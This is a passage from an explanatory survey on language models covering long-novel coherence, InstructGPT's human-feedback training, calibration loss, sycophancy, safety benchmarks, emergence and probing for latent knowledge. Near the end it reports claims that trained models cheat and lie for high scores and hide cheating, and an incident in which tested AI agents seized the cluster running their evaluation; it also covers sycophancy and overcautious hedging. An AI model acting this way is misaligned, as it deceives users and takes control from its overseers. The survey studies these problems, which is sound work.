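- promises the story has yet to keep, such as an unexplained clue.

The model first writes an outline, which stays fixed. For each chapter, it receives the outline and the record but not the earlier chapters, though it can search them, reread them and correct their errors. After writing the chapter, it updates the record and removes any promises that the story has fulfilled. Re3's list of character facts was an early version of such a record.

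Wan and Chen compared NSTAgent with a running summary, using the same outlines for both. The table gives contradictions per 10,000 words in stories of four target lengths.

| Model and method | 10,000 words | 20,000 words | 50,000 words | 100,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, summary | 9.2 | 10.9 | 11.5 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, NSTAgent | 6.4 | 8.4 | 8.9 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, summary | 6.7 | 9.0 | 9.1 | 9.4 |
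| GPT-5.6 Luna, NSTAgent | 6.8 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.2 |

With NSTAgent, a 100,000-word novel had only slightly more contradictions per page than a short story. At 20,000 words, removing the record raised DeepSeek's contradiction rate from 8.4 to 9.4, and removing the tools for searching and correcting raised it to 9.8. Generating a 100,000-word novel with DeepSeek cost about $1.32. At 7.2 contradictions per 10,000 words, the novel would still contain around 70.

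That number depends heavily on the judge, which in this study was DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It found about five types of error per 10,000 words in stories that GPT-5.6 Luna wrote in a single response, nearly 50 times the rate o4-mini found for the older GPT-5. The writing is unlikely to have become that much worse, so probably one judge missed many contradictions or the other flagged many that were not real. Only scores from the same judge are worth comparing.

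### Judging a whole book

Few researchers can pay people to read hundreds of novels, so language models do most of the judging, but they miss more errors as the text gets longer. When Wan and Chen had a model check whole stories by an earlier version of NSTAgent, the reported error rate was about 40% lower at 50,000 words than at 20,000, and it fell by a similar amount again at 100,000. For the comparison above, they therefore had the judge look for errors only in roughly the last 10,000 words, using all the earlier text as evidence.

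People have checked some of these judgements. In *From Personas to Plot* (2026), which compares stories of 20 and 100 pages, the researchers read samples of the AI evaluators' comments alongside the relevant passages and generally agreed with the comments. This shows that most of the reported faults were real, but not how many others the evaluators missed.

Models are less reliable judges of quality. According to the survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), their ratings agree closely with people's when they rank whole systems, but only moderately or weakly on individual stories. More specialised training may help, as the survey reports that NovelCritique, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on readers' book reviews, matched human ratings better than GPT-4o did.

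Blind tests with human readers usually cover much shorter texts. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared AI and expert human writing in excerpts of up to 450 words, on the grounds that an excerpt shows the voice and style a writer must sustain in a longer work. An excerpt cannot show whether the model would sustain them or whether its plot would stay coherent.

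A consistent novel can still be dull. In *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026) argue that training models to be helpful and direct makes their fiction over-explain motives and settle conflicts too quickly. At the start-up Pageshift, they summarised about 6,000 public-domain books by scene and chapter, then trained a model to reverse the process, expanding a prompt into increasingly detailed plans and then into the original text. They report that it beat GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on writing quality, but list consistency over long texts as unsolved.

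Opinions outside research are divided on how well AI can write a book. In *I asked AI to write a novel. It’s not so bad*, the journalist David Corn (2026) gave Claude a premise of a few sentences and received a fifteen-chapter novel within minutes. He was worried by how readable the novel was. Bransford (2026), a book editor, argues in the blog post *If you think AI can write your book* that AI is not good at writing a book, and describes literary agents and journals overwhelmed with machine-written submissions.

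Some of these books do sell. The Decoder's *Human writers face an impossible race against chatbots* describes the novelist Coral Hart, who produced more than 200 romance novels in 2025 with the help of models such as Claude and earned six figures. During an interview, one program generated a complete novel in about 45 minutes. Hart hides the use of AI from readers, so the sales are some evidence that readers accept the books, but not that they would rate them as highly as books written by humans. Hart also finds that chatbots handle slow-building romance badly and tend to jump to the climax.

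## How human feedback changed accuracy and usefulness

For planning, Re3 used a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned to follow instructions. A base model is good at continuing a text but often fails to do what a prompt asks. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, published in January 2022, gives an example. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences, GPT-3 wrote "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old", followed by similar requests about relativity, the big bang and evolution.

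GPT-3 was trained to predict text, and on a web page a request to explain the moon landing could well be one item in a list of exercises. The most likely continuation is then another exercise. GPT-3 may have stored a good deal about the moon landing, but nothing in the prompt made an answer likely. Few-shot prompts get around this by showing questions followed by answers, while training on human feedback makes the model answer by default.

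### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, turned GPT-3 into a model called InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, chosen with a screening test, and took most of their prompts from OpenAI's customers. The training had three steps:

1. **Demonstrations.** Contractors wrote good responses to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to predict these responses token by token.
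2. **Rankings.** For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine responses from the models. The researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, which gives any response a score.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** The fine-tuned model wrote responses to about 31,000 further prompts. The reward model scored them, and the training program adjusted the parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable.

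A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected response. For each pair, the reward model's loss is

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

where r is the score and σ is the same S-shaped function as in the formula for recall. If the preferred response scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, σ(1) is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. With the scores reversed, the loss rises to 1.31. The reward model learned to predict the preferences of contractors outside its training group 69.6% of the time. That is close to the practical limit, since the contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

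In the third step, the model could drift towards odd text that the reward model happens to score highly but people would dislike. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from the score:

reward = r(x, y) − β log( p_new(y | x) / p_demo(y | x) )

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, p_new is the probability of y under the model in training, and p_demo is the probability of y under the model from the first step. With β at 0.02, the penalty for a response that has become 1,000 times more probable is 0.02 × ln(1,000), or about 0.14. Contractors gave poor ratings both to a model trained without the penalty and to one trained with a penalty 100 times stronger.

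This procedure does not check responses against the facts. The researchers told the contractors to consider truthfulness, but to put helpfulness to the user first when the criteria conflicted during training. They asked the contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness only in the final evaluation.

### Preferences and test scores

To evaluate the models, contractors compared responses to prompts from customers whose data had not been used in training. They preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3, which also has 175 billion parameters, 85% of the time. The figure was 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples to help it follow instructions. Even the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT did better than GPT-3 when the researchers compared both with the largest model from the first step.

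A second group of contractors, who had produced none of the training data, had similar preferences. The result also held on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, so it doesn't depend on prompts that suited the new model. But more than half of the customers' prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 15% asked for an answer to a question. The preferences therefore mostly measure how useful the responses were, and are weaker evidence of how accurate they were.

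Contractors measured invented content more directly on tasks such as summarising, where the model must keep to a supplied text. They found information that was not in the text in 41% of GPT-3's responses and 21% of InstructGPT's, across all model sizes combined. This is a large improvement in faithfulness to a source, but these tasks don't measure recall.

The results on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, depend heavily on the prompt. The table shows percentages for the two largest models, whose answers were graded by other models trained for the task. The cautious instruction told the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain.

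| Prompt | GPT-3, true | GPT-3, true and informative | InstructGPT, true | InstructGPT, true and informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six sample questions with answers | 28.4 | 25.1 | 71.2 | 68.9 |
| Cautious instruction | 57.0 | 22.6 | 81.5 | 49.4 |
| Both | 43.8 | 24.2 | 61.0 | 31.5 |

Ouyang and colleagues write that InstructGPT gives true and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, but elsewhere they call the improvements "small but significant". The average over the three prompts (50% against 24%) fits the first description better. Training on demonstrations alone did not achieve this. With the sample questions, the largest model trained only on demonstrations gave true answers 51.5% of the time, but only 27.1% of its answers were both true and informative. The smallest InstructGPT was slightly less truthful than a GPT-3 of the same size.

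The training also lowered some scores on standard benchmarks, an effect the researchers call an alignment tax. To reduce it, they mixed ordinary text prediction on GPT-3's original training data into the third step. The table compares the 175-billion-parameter models. SQuAD 2.0 tests reading comprehension, DROP adds counting and arithmetic, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most plausible continuation of a passage.

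| Test | GPT-3, no examples | Feedback without the mix, no examples | InstructGPT, no examples | GPT-3, with examples | InstructGPT, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 | 69.8 | 69.9 |
| DROP | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 | 35.3 | 33.3 |
| French to English | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 | 39.9 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 | 79.1 | 82.0 |

On DROP, InstructGPT scored little more than half as high as GPT-3 when the prompt contained no examples, but only two points lower when it contained some. A few examples could hardly restore a lost ability, so much of the apparent decline probably came from a change in how the model answered. InstructGPT's translation score stayed about three points below GPT-3's even with examples.

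### Whether the training adds knowledge

The small InstructGPT model can't have won its comparison with the largest GPT-3 by recalling more facts. Before any human feedback, the largest GPT-3 answered more than twice as many TriviaQA questions as the 1.3-billion-parameter version, and a few tens of thousands of prompts are far too few to close that gap. According to *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), training with human feedback "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had, because it uses less than 2% of the compute and data of pre-training. For the largest model, the third step took 60 units of compute, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3's pre-training.

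That argument concerns how much the training could add, and Ouyang and colleagues did not measure closed-book trivia scores before and after. OpenAI reported a closer comparison in its March 2023 announcement of GPT-4. Human feedback training did not improve the model's exam results, and it lowered them unless the developers took care to prevent this. The same training greatly improved the model's score on TruthfulQA, where the base model had been only slightly better than GPT-3.5. Both results are what one would expect if the training mostly affects which stored answers a model gives.

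In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when fine-tuning data contains new facts, using a base model from Google's PaLM 2 series. They asked the model each question with ten different prompts and collected one greedy answer and 16 random samples from each. They then sorted the facts by how often the answers were right and fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size. The table shows exact-match accuracy on other questions, at the best point in training and after 50 passes through the data.

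| Facts used for fine-tuning | Best point (%) | After 50 passes (%) | After 50 passes, on facts the base model always recalled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy answer always right | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.4 |
| Greedy answer sometimes right | 43.6 | 43.2 | 97.5 |
| Right only in random samples | 39.2 | 35.4 | 73.5 |
| Never right | 37.5 | 25.8 | 55.8 |

In the last row, the model missed nearly half of the facts it had previously recalled every time, after learning a set of unfamiliar facts. Long training alone cannot explain this, because 50 passes through familiar facts did almost no harm.

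The model learned unfamiliar facts much more slowly than familiar ones, and the damage appeared as it learned them. Across mixtures of the two, a simple formula described the result well (R² = 0.86):

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

where k and u are the familiar and unfamiliar examples the model has learned, as shares of the whole training set. With a set that is half of each, accuracy is about 40.6% when the model has learned only the familiar half, and 36.4% when it has learned everything. Accuracy also fell on types of question that were not in the fine-tuning data. Gekhman and colleagues infer that the model picks up a general habit of giving answers it has no basis for. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a more specific finding, that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts.

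The experiment covered one model and short factual questions, and it used no human rankings. Still, it identifies a risk in the first step of InstructGPT's training, where demonstrations written by contractors may include facts that the model never stored. The harm to InstructGPT was probably limited, because the model that went on to reinforcement learning had seen the demonstrations only twice.

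Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unfamiliar questions with "I don't know" in the training data. When half the training questions were unfamiliar, a model with ordinary fine-tuning answered 43 of every 100 test questions correctly and 57 incorrectly at its best point in training. With the replacements, the model answered 36 correctly and 22 incorrectly, and declined the rest. This removed most of the errors, but also about seven correct answers per 100 questions.

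### Confidence after human feedback

OpenAI also reported that the GPT-4 base model was highly calibrated, and that later training weakened the match between its confidence and its accuracy.

The objectives of the two kinds of training suggest why. Suppose a model is unsure between two answers and the first is right 60% of the time. In pre-training, it gets the lowest average loss by giving that answer a probability of 60%. Reinforcement learning rewards it for producing whichever answer scores higher. With a penalty like InstructGPT's, and ignoring the mixed-in text prediction, the best possible probabilities are

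p_new(y | x) ∝ p_demo(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β )

If the first answer scores 0.1 higher, its odds grow by a factor of exp(0.1/0.02), or about 148. The model's probability of giving that answer rises from 60% to 99.6%, although the answer is still right only 60% of the time. Real training may not go this far, but it pushes in that direction.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) supports this account with a comparison of three versions of the same 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The base model and a version fine-tuned on demonstrations were better calibrated than the third version, which was also trained on ranked pairs of answers and was significantly miscalibrated. This additional training used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which does not require a separate reward model.

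A model that has lost some calibration can still be better calibrated than an older model. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 on multiple-choice practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4 was right on 93% of the answers to which it gave an average probability of 96%, while GPT-3.5 was right on only 55% of answers with similar probabilities.

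In more recent open models, instruction tuning has a large effect on short factual answers. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, gave 22,267 questions from PopQA and TriviaQA to five base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and their instruction-tuned versions. They took the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities as its confidence and counted wrong answers with a confidence of at least 95%. The last two columns are calculated from the published counts.

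| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, tuned | Confident answers that were right, base (%) | Confident answers that were right, tuned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 96 | 75 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 97 | 74 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 97 | 89 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 97 | 89 |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 96 | 77 |

Confident errors became 10 to 35 times more common, partly because the tuned models gave far more confident answers overall. The last two columns are therefore a better guide to how far a user could trust a high probability, and they still show a clear decline.

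Huang and colleagues' figures don't support their claim that most of the increase in confident errors comes from changes in the parameters. When they removed the chat format from the prompts, the tuned Mistral-7B made 864 confident errors instead of 1,630, compared with 63 for the base model, so about half of the increase remained. About a third remained for Qwen3-8B, and about 15% for an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA. The chat format could raise the measured confidence simply because an answer that repeats the question's words contains many tokens that are easy to predict.

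The tuned models also tended to repeat their confident errors. When the researchers randomly sampled ten more answers, 68.4% of these errors recurred with the same wrong name. A method that detects errors by checking whether repeated answers agree in meaning worked fairly well on base models (0.78, where 0.5 is chance) but scored only 0.51 on tuned ones.

Developers can recover some of the lost calibration. In one experiment, Huang and colleagues limited how far DPO could widen the gap between preferred and rejected answers, which cut confident errors by up to 35.3% compared with standard DPO. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) uses a base model to adjust the trained model's confidence without changing the trained model itself. With Google's Gemma 3 as the base model, this method reduced GPT-4o's average gap between confidence and accuracy from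 21.2% to 7.0%.

### Agreement with users' mistakes

A person who believes something false may prefer an answer that agrees with it, and a reward model trained on such preferences will learn to score agreement highly. Researchers call the resulting behaviour sycophancy. A model can also accept a user's mistake because its training contained few examples of correcting mistakes.

Ouyang and colleagues give the second explanation for one of InstructGPT's errors. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT generated several theories, including that a sock helps the brain return from its altered state. The answer included a caveat that no hard scientific evidence supports these theories, but no statement that the practice is not important. GPT-3's answer was also based on the false premise, with the explanation that eating socks gives a taste of enlightenment. Human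 feedback therefore did not create this error, but it did make the answer sound more reasonable.

InstructGPT also sometimes hedged when the answer was clear. For example, it responded that nobody could accurately predict what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed. Ouyang and colleagues had told contractors to reward humility, and suspect that the reward model learned to favour hedging from the contractors' preferences.

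GPT-4 still had the problem in 2023, when OpenAI described it as sometimes "overly gullible" about obvious false statements from users. In 2026, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* still listed sycophancy among the effects of human feedback training, citing 2024 work in which models adjusted their confidence to fit a user's beliefs. It also cites evidence of an opposite bias, in which instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer supplied by a user. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) treats this bias as a fundamental cause of poor calibration. How a model responds to a mistaken user may therefore depend on whether it has already given an answer.

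### ChatGPT

At the end of November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free research preview. OpenAI had fine-tuned it from a model in the GPT-3.5 series that finished training early that year. The release post (OpenAI, 2022) describes the same three training steps as for InstructGPT, with conversations added. Human trainers wrote dialogues, playing both the user and the assistant, and ranked alternative replies from the model.

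OpenAI's post introducing ChatGPT includes an example in which it handles a false premise better than InstructGPT. When asked about Christopher Columbus coming to the US in 2015, InstructGPT wrote that Columbus was very excited to be there. ChatGPT pointed out that he died in 1506, then offered to imagine the visit. OpenAI chose this single example, so it doesn't show how often ChatGPT corrected its users.

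OpenAI stated several limits at the outset. ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible but incorrect or nonsensical answers, and the company gave three reasons why this was hard to fix:

- Reinforcement learning had no source of truth to check answers against.
- Training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer.
- Demonstrations misled it, because the ideal answer depends on what the model knows, while the trainer writes down what a person knows.

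Later experiments by Gekhman and colleagues closely fit the last two points. OpenAI also warned that ChatGPT might say it did not know an answer, then answer correctly when the question was slightly reworded, so it could fail to recall facts it had stored. It usually guessed what an ambiguous question meant instead of asking. It also wrote too much, partly because the trainers preferred longer answers that looked more thorough.

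By 5 December, ChatGPT had more than a million users, according to OpenAI's chief executive, quoted in Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT banned on Q&A site over ‘substantially harmful’ answers*. Some users posted its answers on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. The moderators temporarily banned such posts that month. Vice's *Stack Overflow Bans ChatGPT For Constantly Giving Wrong Answers* reports that they considered the answers wrong too often and the posts substantially harmful to people looking for help.

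Platformer's *The promise and the peril of ChatGPT* quotes the moderators' main concern, which was that wrong answers "typically look like they might be good" and take almost no effort to produce. Many people were posting them without the expertise or willingness to check them first. The site relied on volunteers to judge answers, and an expert needed far longer to check each plausible wrong answer than a user needed to generate it.

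## Whether alignment kept pace with capability

Human feedback made models more useful but worsened their calibration, so whether alignment kept pace with capability in these years depends on the measure.

Comparing how fast alignment and capability improved requires a measure of each that does not rise merely because the other does. A simple count of errors does not meet this requirement. Suppose one model answers 40% of the questions on a test correctly, a later model answers 80% correctly, and both give false answers to all the rest. False answers fall from 60 to 20 per 100 questions, although the later model is no more likely to decline a question it cannot answer correctly. The hallucination rate used in AA-Omniscience, which excludes the questions a model answers correctly, would be 100% for both.

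Capability scores can also rise for the wrong reason. For example, GPT-3's score on Natural Questions rose when examples in the prompt showed it the expected form of answer.

### Safety benchmarks that track capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked how many safety benchmarks meet this condition. They gathered the scores of 27 base models and 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, including LAMBADA and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Their method has three steps:

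1. Rescale the scores on each test so that they have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
2. Find the weighted sum of the tests on which the models differ most (the first principal component). A model's value on this sum is its capability score. For chat models, this one number captures 70.8% of the variation across all the tests.
3. Rank the models by capability score and by a safety benchmark, and correlate the two rankings. Identical rankings give 100% and reversed ones give −100%.

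They also correlated each benchmark with training compute, where they could find or estimate it. The table shows some of the results for chat models. Higher scores always mean safer behaviour.

| Benchmark | What it rewards | Correlation with capability (%) | Correlation with compute (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2 | 81.6 |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2 | 83.1 |
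| MT-Bench | conversation of the kind people prefer | 78.7 | 79.8 |
| Discrim-Eval | treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2 | 34.2 |
| MACHIAVELLI | avoiding ruthless choices in text games | −49.9 | −31.6 |
| Sycophancy | not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8 | −66.8 |

Capability tests correlate with one another at 67.5% on average, so TruthfulQA appears to track capability as closely as most capability tests do. The comparison is slightly unfair, because a score combined from 12 tests is less noisy than a score from any one of them. Among base models, TruthfulQA's correlation was 69.7%, which fits the rising scores in the Gopher family better than the falling scores in GPT-3.

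Because TruthfulQA scores correlate so strongly with capability, a higher score is not by itself evidence that alignment is catching up. Alignment work could still have had an effect. Developers with the most compute probably also spend the most on human feedback, which could explain part of the 81.2% correlation, though not the result in base models, which had no such training. TruthfulQA scores also rose faster with capability among chat models than among base models, so the later training may well have contributed to the increase.

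For calibration, the answer depends on the formula. Ren and colleagues compared two measures with accuracy on MMLU. One, the root mean square calibration error, measures only the gap between confidence and accuracy, and its correlation with accuracy was 20.1%. The other, the Brier score, averages the squared difference between each probability and what turned out to be true, and its correlation was 95.5%. An invented example with two perfectly calibrated models shows why:

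- A model that is 60% confident and right 60% of the time has a Brier score of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24.
- A model that is 90% confident and right 90% of the time has a Brier score of 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09.

Lower is better, so the second model seems far better calibrated, although neither has any calibration error at all. It simply knows more.

Calibration error is one of the few measures that could show alignment catching up with capability, but the results are discouraging. Across developers, more accurate models were hardly better calibrated, and chat models had 11.5% higher error on average than base models. Kadavath and colleagues found that calibration improved with size, but they compared base models from a single developer.

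The sycophancy result is worse because more capable models agreed with users more. The correlation was almost the same in base models (−65.6%), which suggests that human feedback is not the only cause.

Low correlation does not guarantee quality either. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic gave the example of a test that counts refusals. A model that declined every question about suicide would score well but fail people who need help. TruthfulQA's truth score has the same weakness.

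### Exam scores and forecasts

Language models improved faster than professional forecasters expected on MMLU, a benchmark that depends heavily on factual knowledge. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group opened a contest in which the forecasters predicted the best scores on four benchmarks, with prizes for accuracy. GPT-3 had scored 43.9% on MMLU, and the forecasters expected the best score to reach 57.1% by June 2022 and 63.4% by June 2023. Chinchilla scored 67.6% in March 2022, passing the second forecast 15 months early.

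The forecasters were less accurate on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The best score was 6.9% when the contest opened, and they expected 12.7% by June 2022. A model reached 50.3% on the day the forecast fell due. Steinhardt had also paid a second group with a good forecasting record to predict scores on MATH, and 50.3% was near the 75th percentile of that group's forecast for 2026.

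Some of the surprise came from the contest website, which limited how wide a range forecasters could enter on some questions and so may have made them look more certain than they were. People also learned from the miss. In mid-2022 Steinhardt predicted scores for the following summer, and the actual results fell at the 41st percentile of his range for MATH and the 66th for MMLU.

When capability beats a forecast, that is evidence about alignment only if someone forecast alignment too. The contest's closest question to alignment was whether image classifiers could withstand small, deliberate changes to a picture. Progress there was somewhat slower than forecast. The forecasters thus underestimated progress on two tests of knowledge and reasoning and overestimated it on a test of reliability, as one would expect if capability was advancing faster than alignment. But this is only one reliability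 benchmark, it covers only images, and the contest had no question on truthfulness or calibration.

### Abrupt gains

If abilities appear suddenly as models grow, tests on a smaller model give little warning of what the next one can do, and alignment work starts late. Scaling laws don't predict such jumps on particular tasks. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of three-digit addition in GPT-3. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion-parameter version got 8%, and the largest got 80%.

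In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so it can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. They list dozens of cases, including TruthfulQA, where the smaller Gopher models scored no better than chance and the largest scored more than 20 points above it.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from the scoring. As in LeCun's argument about compounding errors, an answer of L tokens is entirely right with a probability of roughly p^L if each token is right with probability p. For five-token answers, a steady improvement per token looks like this:

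| Accuracy per token (%) | Whole answer right (%) |
|---|---|
| 50 | 3 |
| 70 | 17 |
| 90 | 59 |
| 98 | 90 |

When the researchers scored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong digits, its performance improved smoothly instead of jumping. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

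This account of the curves is convincing, but it is less reassuring than the title suggests. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a program with one wrong line may not run. The all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters to people who rely on the result or have to defend against it. Smooth underlying progress helps them only if somebody has chosen the right finer measure beforehand.

Factual recall is a poor example of emergence because GPT-3's closed-book scores rose fairly steadily with size. But concern about emergence has continued since the argument about arithmetic, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale.

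### Whether alignment has a curve of its own

Developers could calculate in advance how far additional compute would lower a model's loss, but they had no similar formula for making a model honest. On this view, capability will keep pulling ahead because extra spending reliably improves it but does not reliably improve honesty.

Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of human feedback training and now a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, defends a strong version of the concern that alignment is falling behind capability. In lectures published in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he argues that AI will speed up AI research, while training increasingly produces models that cheat and lie to get high scores. Penalising the cheating sometimes leads models to hide it better, and he thinks no proposed remedy is yet dependable. He would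 put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has voiced a milder form of the concern. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), a hostile article, quotes his warning that AI development "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems".

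Taken literally, the claim that alignment has no curves is false. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found a formula for one part of human feedback training. They used a large reward model in place of human judgement and trained language models against smaller copies of it. The score from the large model followed

R(d) = d × (α − β ln d)

where d measures how far the language model has moved from its starting point, and α and β are fitted constants. The score rises at first, then falls as the language model exploits the smaller reward model's mistakes. Larger reward models allowed more training before that happened.

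But a developer can use this formula only to estimate how long an imperfect reward stays useful, not to get a correct one. If the people who supply the rankings like to be agreed with, the large reward model will have the same bias as the small one. The weaker claim therefore still holds. Nobody had an equation for predicting truthfulness from compute, and sycophancy increased with scale.

### Whether better models are easier to align

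Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic took a more hopeful view in their 2022 paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant. Training on human feedback lowered their small models' scores on ordinary benchmarks. It raised the scores of their models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters when the prompt contained no examples, and left them about the same when the prompt contained some. They call this an alignment bonus. If it holds generally, developers have a commercial reason to train models this way, and the training has more capability to build on as models get larger.

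The contractors' preference for InstructGPT over GPT-3 fits that account, as does much of what Ren and colleagues found. A larger model understands a request better, so it needs less help to carry it out. The hopeful view is probably right about following instructions.

The commercial incentive to align models is weaker where people's immediate preferences and their interests differ, as with sycophancy. Some precautions also put developers at a commercial disadvantage. In a reply printed in Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei writes that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons also block legitimate biologists, and that competitors sometimes advertise their looser filters. He adds that the company had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but kept them from general release until June, and that it probably lost much of its lead as a result. Amodei was answering a critic and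 had reason to stress the sacrifices. These precautions are safeguards against misuse and not alignment in the narrow sense, but customers evidently will not pay for everything that makes a model safer.

### Institutions and the pace of effects

Rapid improvement in models may be weak evidence of danger. A model can get better at answering trivia and keeping a ten-page story consistent without learning to break into a computer. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026) argue more broadly that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They do not expect progress to stall. They call AI transformative, take the automation of AI research seriously, and see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They want to reform institutions and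 call society's resilience the most neglected defence.

The gap between the two kinds of task matches the record on coherence, where models improved faster at keeping a running total than at keeping a novel consistent. The Stack Overflow ban also supports part of their case, since the moderators responded to ChatGPT's errors with a rule, without any change to the model. But they had to write the rule within days of the release, and institutions can control how quickly a model's effects spread only if they have time to respond.

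The argument is weakest for harms that don't depend on anyone adopting the technology. Christiano and Wiblin describe an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computing cluster running their own evaluation. No business or government had to reorganise first. Christiano thinks the incident unfolded almost as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents lacked the ambition and didn't treat people as obstacles. He and Kapoor and colleagues therefore disagree partly about whether the harms that matter most spread through use or begin inside a laboratory, a question that closed-book scores and story ratings can't settle.

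They do bear on one part of alignment, however. The more a model has stored, the fewer of its false answers ignorance can excuse.

### Not knowing a fact and not reporting it

A model can answer wrongly because it never stored a fact, which calls for more training text, or because it has the fact available but outputs something else, which calls for different training. Either could explain GPT-3's answer about seven years of bad luck, or any other wrong answer on a benchmark, because both kinds of error receive the same score.

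Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who expects AI to become dangerous soon, believes that current models lie. Prospect quotes him as saying that researchers have caught AIs doing so and are "pretty sure they knew that the thing they were saying was false". To check such a claim, a researcher has to find out what a model has stored without relying on its answers.

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to do so in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. The method, contrast-consistent search, looks for truth in a model's activations, the vectors it computes while processing a text. It works as follows:

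1. Turn each question into two statements, one answering yes and one answering no.
2. Run the model on both and save an activation vector for each.
3. Subtract the average "yes" vector from all the "yes" vectors, and do the same for "no", so that the words themselves no longer give the answer away.
4. Train a simple classifier that converts a vector into a probability, p, that the statement is true.

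The classifier never sees the right answers. It learns only from two requirements, that the probabilities of a statement and its opposite should add up to 1, and that they should not both be 0.5:

loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min(p(yes), p(no))²

Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the classifier was on average 4 percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers. It stayed accurate when prompts led a model to give wrong answers, which is the paper's best evidence that a model can hold information its output contradicts.

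The weakness is that many things besides truth come in consistent opposites. In *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that almost any yes-or-no feature of the text can satisfy the loss equally well. They then added one of two irrelevant words to each example, and the classifier often learned to detect which word had been added. When they added the opinion of an invented character called Alice, it often learned to detect her opinion. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) found that such classifiers could fail on simple negations of the statements they had been trained on.

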